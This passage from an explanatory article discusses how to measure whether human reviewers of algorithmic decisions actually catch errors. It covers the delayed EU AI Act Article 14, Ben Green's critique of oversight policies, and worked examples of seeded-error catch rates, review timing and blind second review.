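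Article 14 does not yet apply. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Some software will remain outside the Act. Uber's ERAF, for example, might not count as AI if it only applied rules that people had written, although Article 22 would still cover it.

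Neither law nor the Dutch guidance sets a minimum time per case or a minimum catch rate. An organisation can therefore have a trained reviewer with full authority to refuse and still not know whether that person finds any errors.

### Whether oversight rules protect flawed systems

Ben Green argues that such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Research suggests that people often cannot. In Green's view, the policies then give governments a false sense of security and help them justify using flawed algorithms. They also let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility, because a human has always approved the result.

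In an invented example, an office makes 100 errors in every 10,000 decisions without software. A new system would make 200, and reviewers would catch 40, leaving 160. If the office would have bought the software anyway, the reviewers prevent 40 errors. But if it bought the software only because the reviewers made it seem safe, there are 60 more errors than before. Much of the disagreement about oversight rules is about which of these situations is more common, and Green's survey of policies doesn't measure that.

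There are good reasons to keep the rules. Without Article 22, the Uber drivers would have had no right to object that a computer had decided alone, and the company would have had less reason to interview anyone. Human reviewers can also hear facts missing from the data. Van Terheyden got his money because someone with access to his medical record and the power to overrule Cigna looked at his case.

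Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. He also wants the public to be able to examine and approve that justification before the agency adopts the system. The Dutch conditions for risk selection partly meet these demands, since they require an investigation of discrimination in advance. They would be stronger if the agency also had to measure how many wrong selections its officials catch.

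### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

The most direct way to get that evidence is to place known mistakes, or *seeded errors*, among real cases and count how many the reviewers correct. Airport security does this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reacts.

Suppose reviewers in an office handle 10,000 drafted decisions in a month. They approve 9,950 and reject 50, so the log shows an approval rate of 99.5%. As with the approvals of AI agents, this could mean excellent drafts or careless reviewers. During the same month, the office plants 100 wrong decisions, which it counts separately, and the reviewers reject 20 of them:

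catch rate = 20 / 100 = 20%

The 95% confidence interval for the share of planted errors caught runs from about 13% to 29%, so the reviewers probably miss at least seven in ten. Their rejections are not entirely random, though, because someone who rejected 0.5% of cases without looking would catch only one planted error in 200 on average.

The office can now estimate how many real errors got through. It has an expert examine the 50 real cases that the reviewers rejected, and 40 turn out to have been wrong. If those 40 are 20% of the errors, then:

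errors in the drafts ≈ 40 / 0.20 = 200

errors approved ≈ 200 − 40 = 160

The confidence interval implies between about 100 and 260 approved errors. The other ten rejections were false corrections if the reviewers replaced correct decisions with wrong ones.

This estimate assumes that planted errors are as easy to find as real ones. If the office copies them from past mistakes, the list will leave out the hardest errors, which nobody noticed, and the catch rate will look too high. The office should also include omissions and errors in both directions, because reviewers may catch overpayments and miss underpayments.

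Planting too many errors would also distort the result, because reviewers may pay more attention when errors are common. In this example the planted cases raise the share of wrong decisions from 2% to about 3%, which is probably tolerable. Staff should know that the office runs such tests, but not which cases it has planted. The software must stop every planted case before it affects anyone, even if the reviewer approves it.

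The number of planted errors determines how precise the answer is:

| Planted errors | Caught | Catch rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20% | 6% to 51% |
| 20 | 4 | 20% | 8% to 42% |
| 100 | 20 | 20% | 13% to 29% |
| 400 | 80 | 20% | 16% to 24% |

If ten reviewers share the 100 planted errors, each sees only ten. A reviewer who catches two may be no worse than one who catches four, so the office should not use one month's results to punish individuals. A low result for the whole group is more likely to come from the workload, the screen or the training.

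Records of which files the reviewers opened can help to find the cause. Suppose they opened the file in only 40 of the 100 planted cases and made all 20 of their corrections in those. Then *a*, the chance of looking, is 0.4, and *d* × *c*, the chance of detecting and correcting an error after looking, is 0.5. More time might raise *a*, while raising *d* × *c* may require training, better information or an easier way to reject a case.

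The office should also follow the 20 rejected cases until just before the decisions would take effect. If a supervisor or the software restores some of the original decisions, the reviewers had less power to reject them than it appeared on screen.

### Checking the result in other ways

Timing is easier to measure than a catch rate because most systems already record it. The office can ask a few experienced reviewers to check some cases properly and note the shortest time any of them takes. If the shortest time is 40 seconds, approvals that took three seconds were almost certainly not reviews. The office should look at individual times because an average can hide very short ones. For example, nine approvals of one second and one of 91 seconds average ten seconds.

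When a system approves cases in batches, the office needs to divide the review time by the number of cases. Otherwise a ten-second review of 50 claims appears in the log as 50 reviews of ten seconds each.

A *blind second review* can show whether the planted errors were realistic. The office gives a random sample of approved cases to a second person, who sees neither the first reviewer's decision nor the software's suggestion. Suppose this person examines 300 cases and finds that five were wrong, or 1.7% (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 3.8%). At that rate, all 9,950 approvals would include about 166 errors, close to the 160 estimated from the planted cases. If the second reviewer had found 15, it would probably mean that the planted errors were easier to spot than the real ones.

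The second reviewer also makes mistakes, and may make the same ones as the software. For difficult cases, the office needs an expert with more time than the first reviewer had, or facts that arrive later. Checking cases this way is much slower than asking someone to click again, so the office would do it only for a sample.

If the office has an independent estimate of how many drafts are wrong, it can also use the number of changes to calculate the largest share of errors that reviewers could be catching, as with the AI agent's approvals. For example, if 2% of drafts are wrong and reviewers change 0.5%, they catch at most a quarter of the errors.

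Successful appeals are a much poorer substitute for that estimate. In one document, Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PXDX denial. Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials, 1,000 of them wrong, and 5% of the wrongly denied patients appeal. Even if all 50 win, the insurer reverses only 0.5% of its denials, although 10% were wrong.
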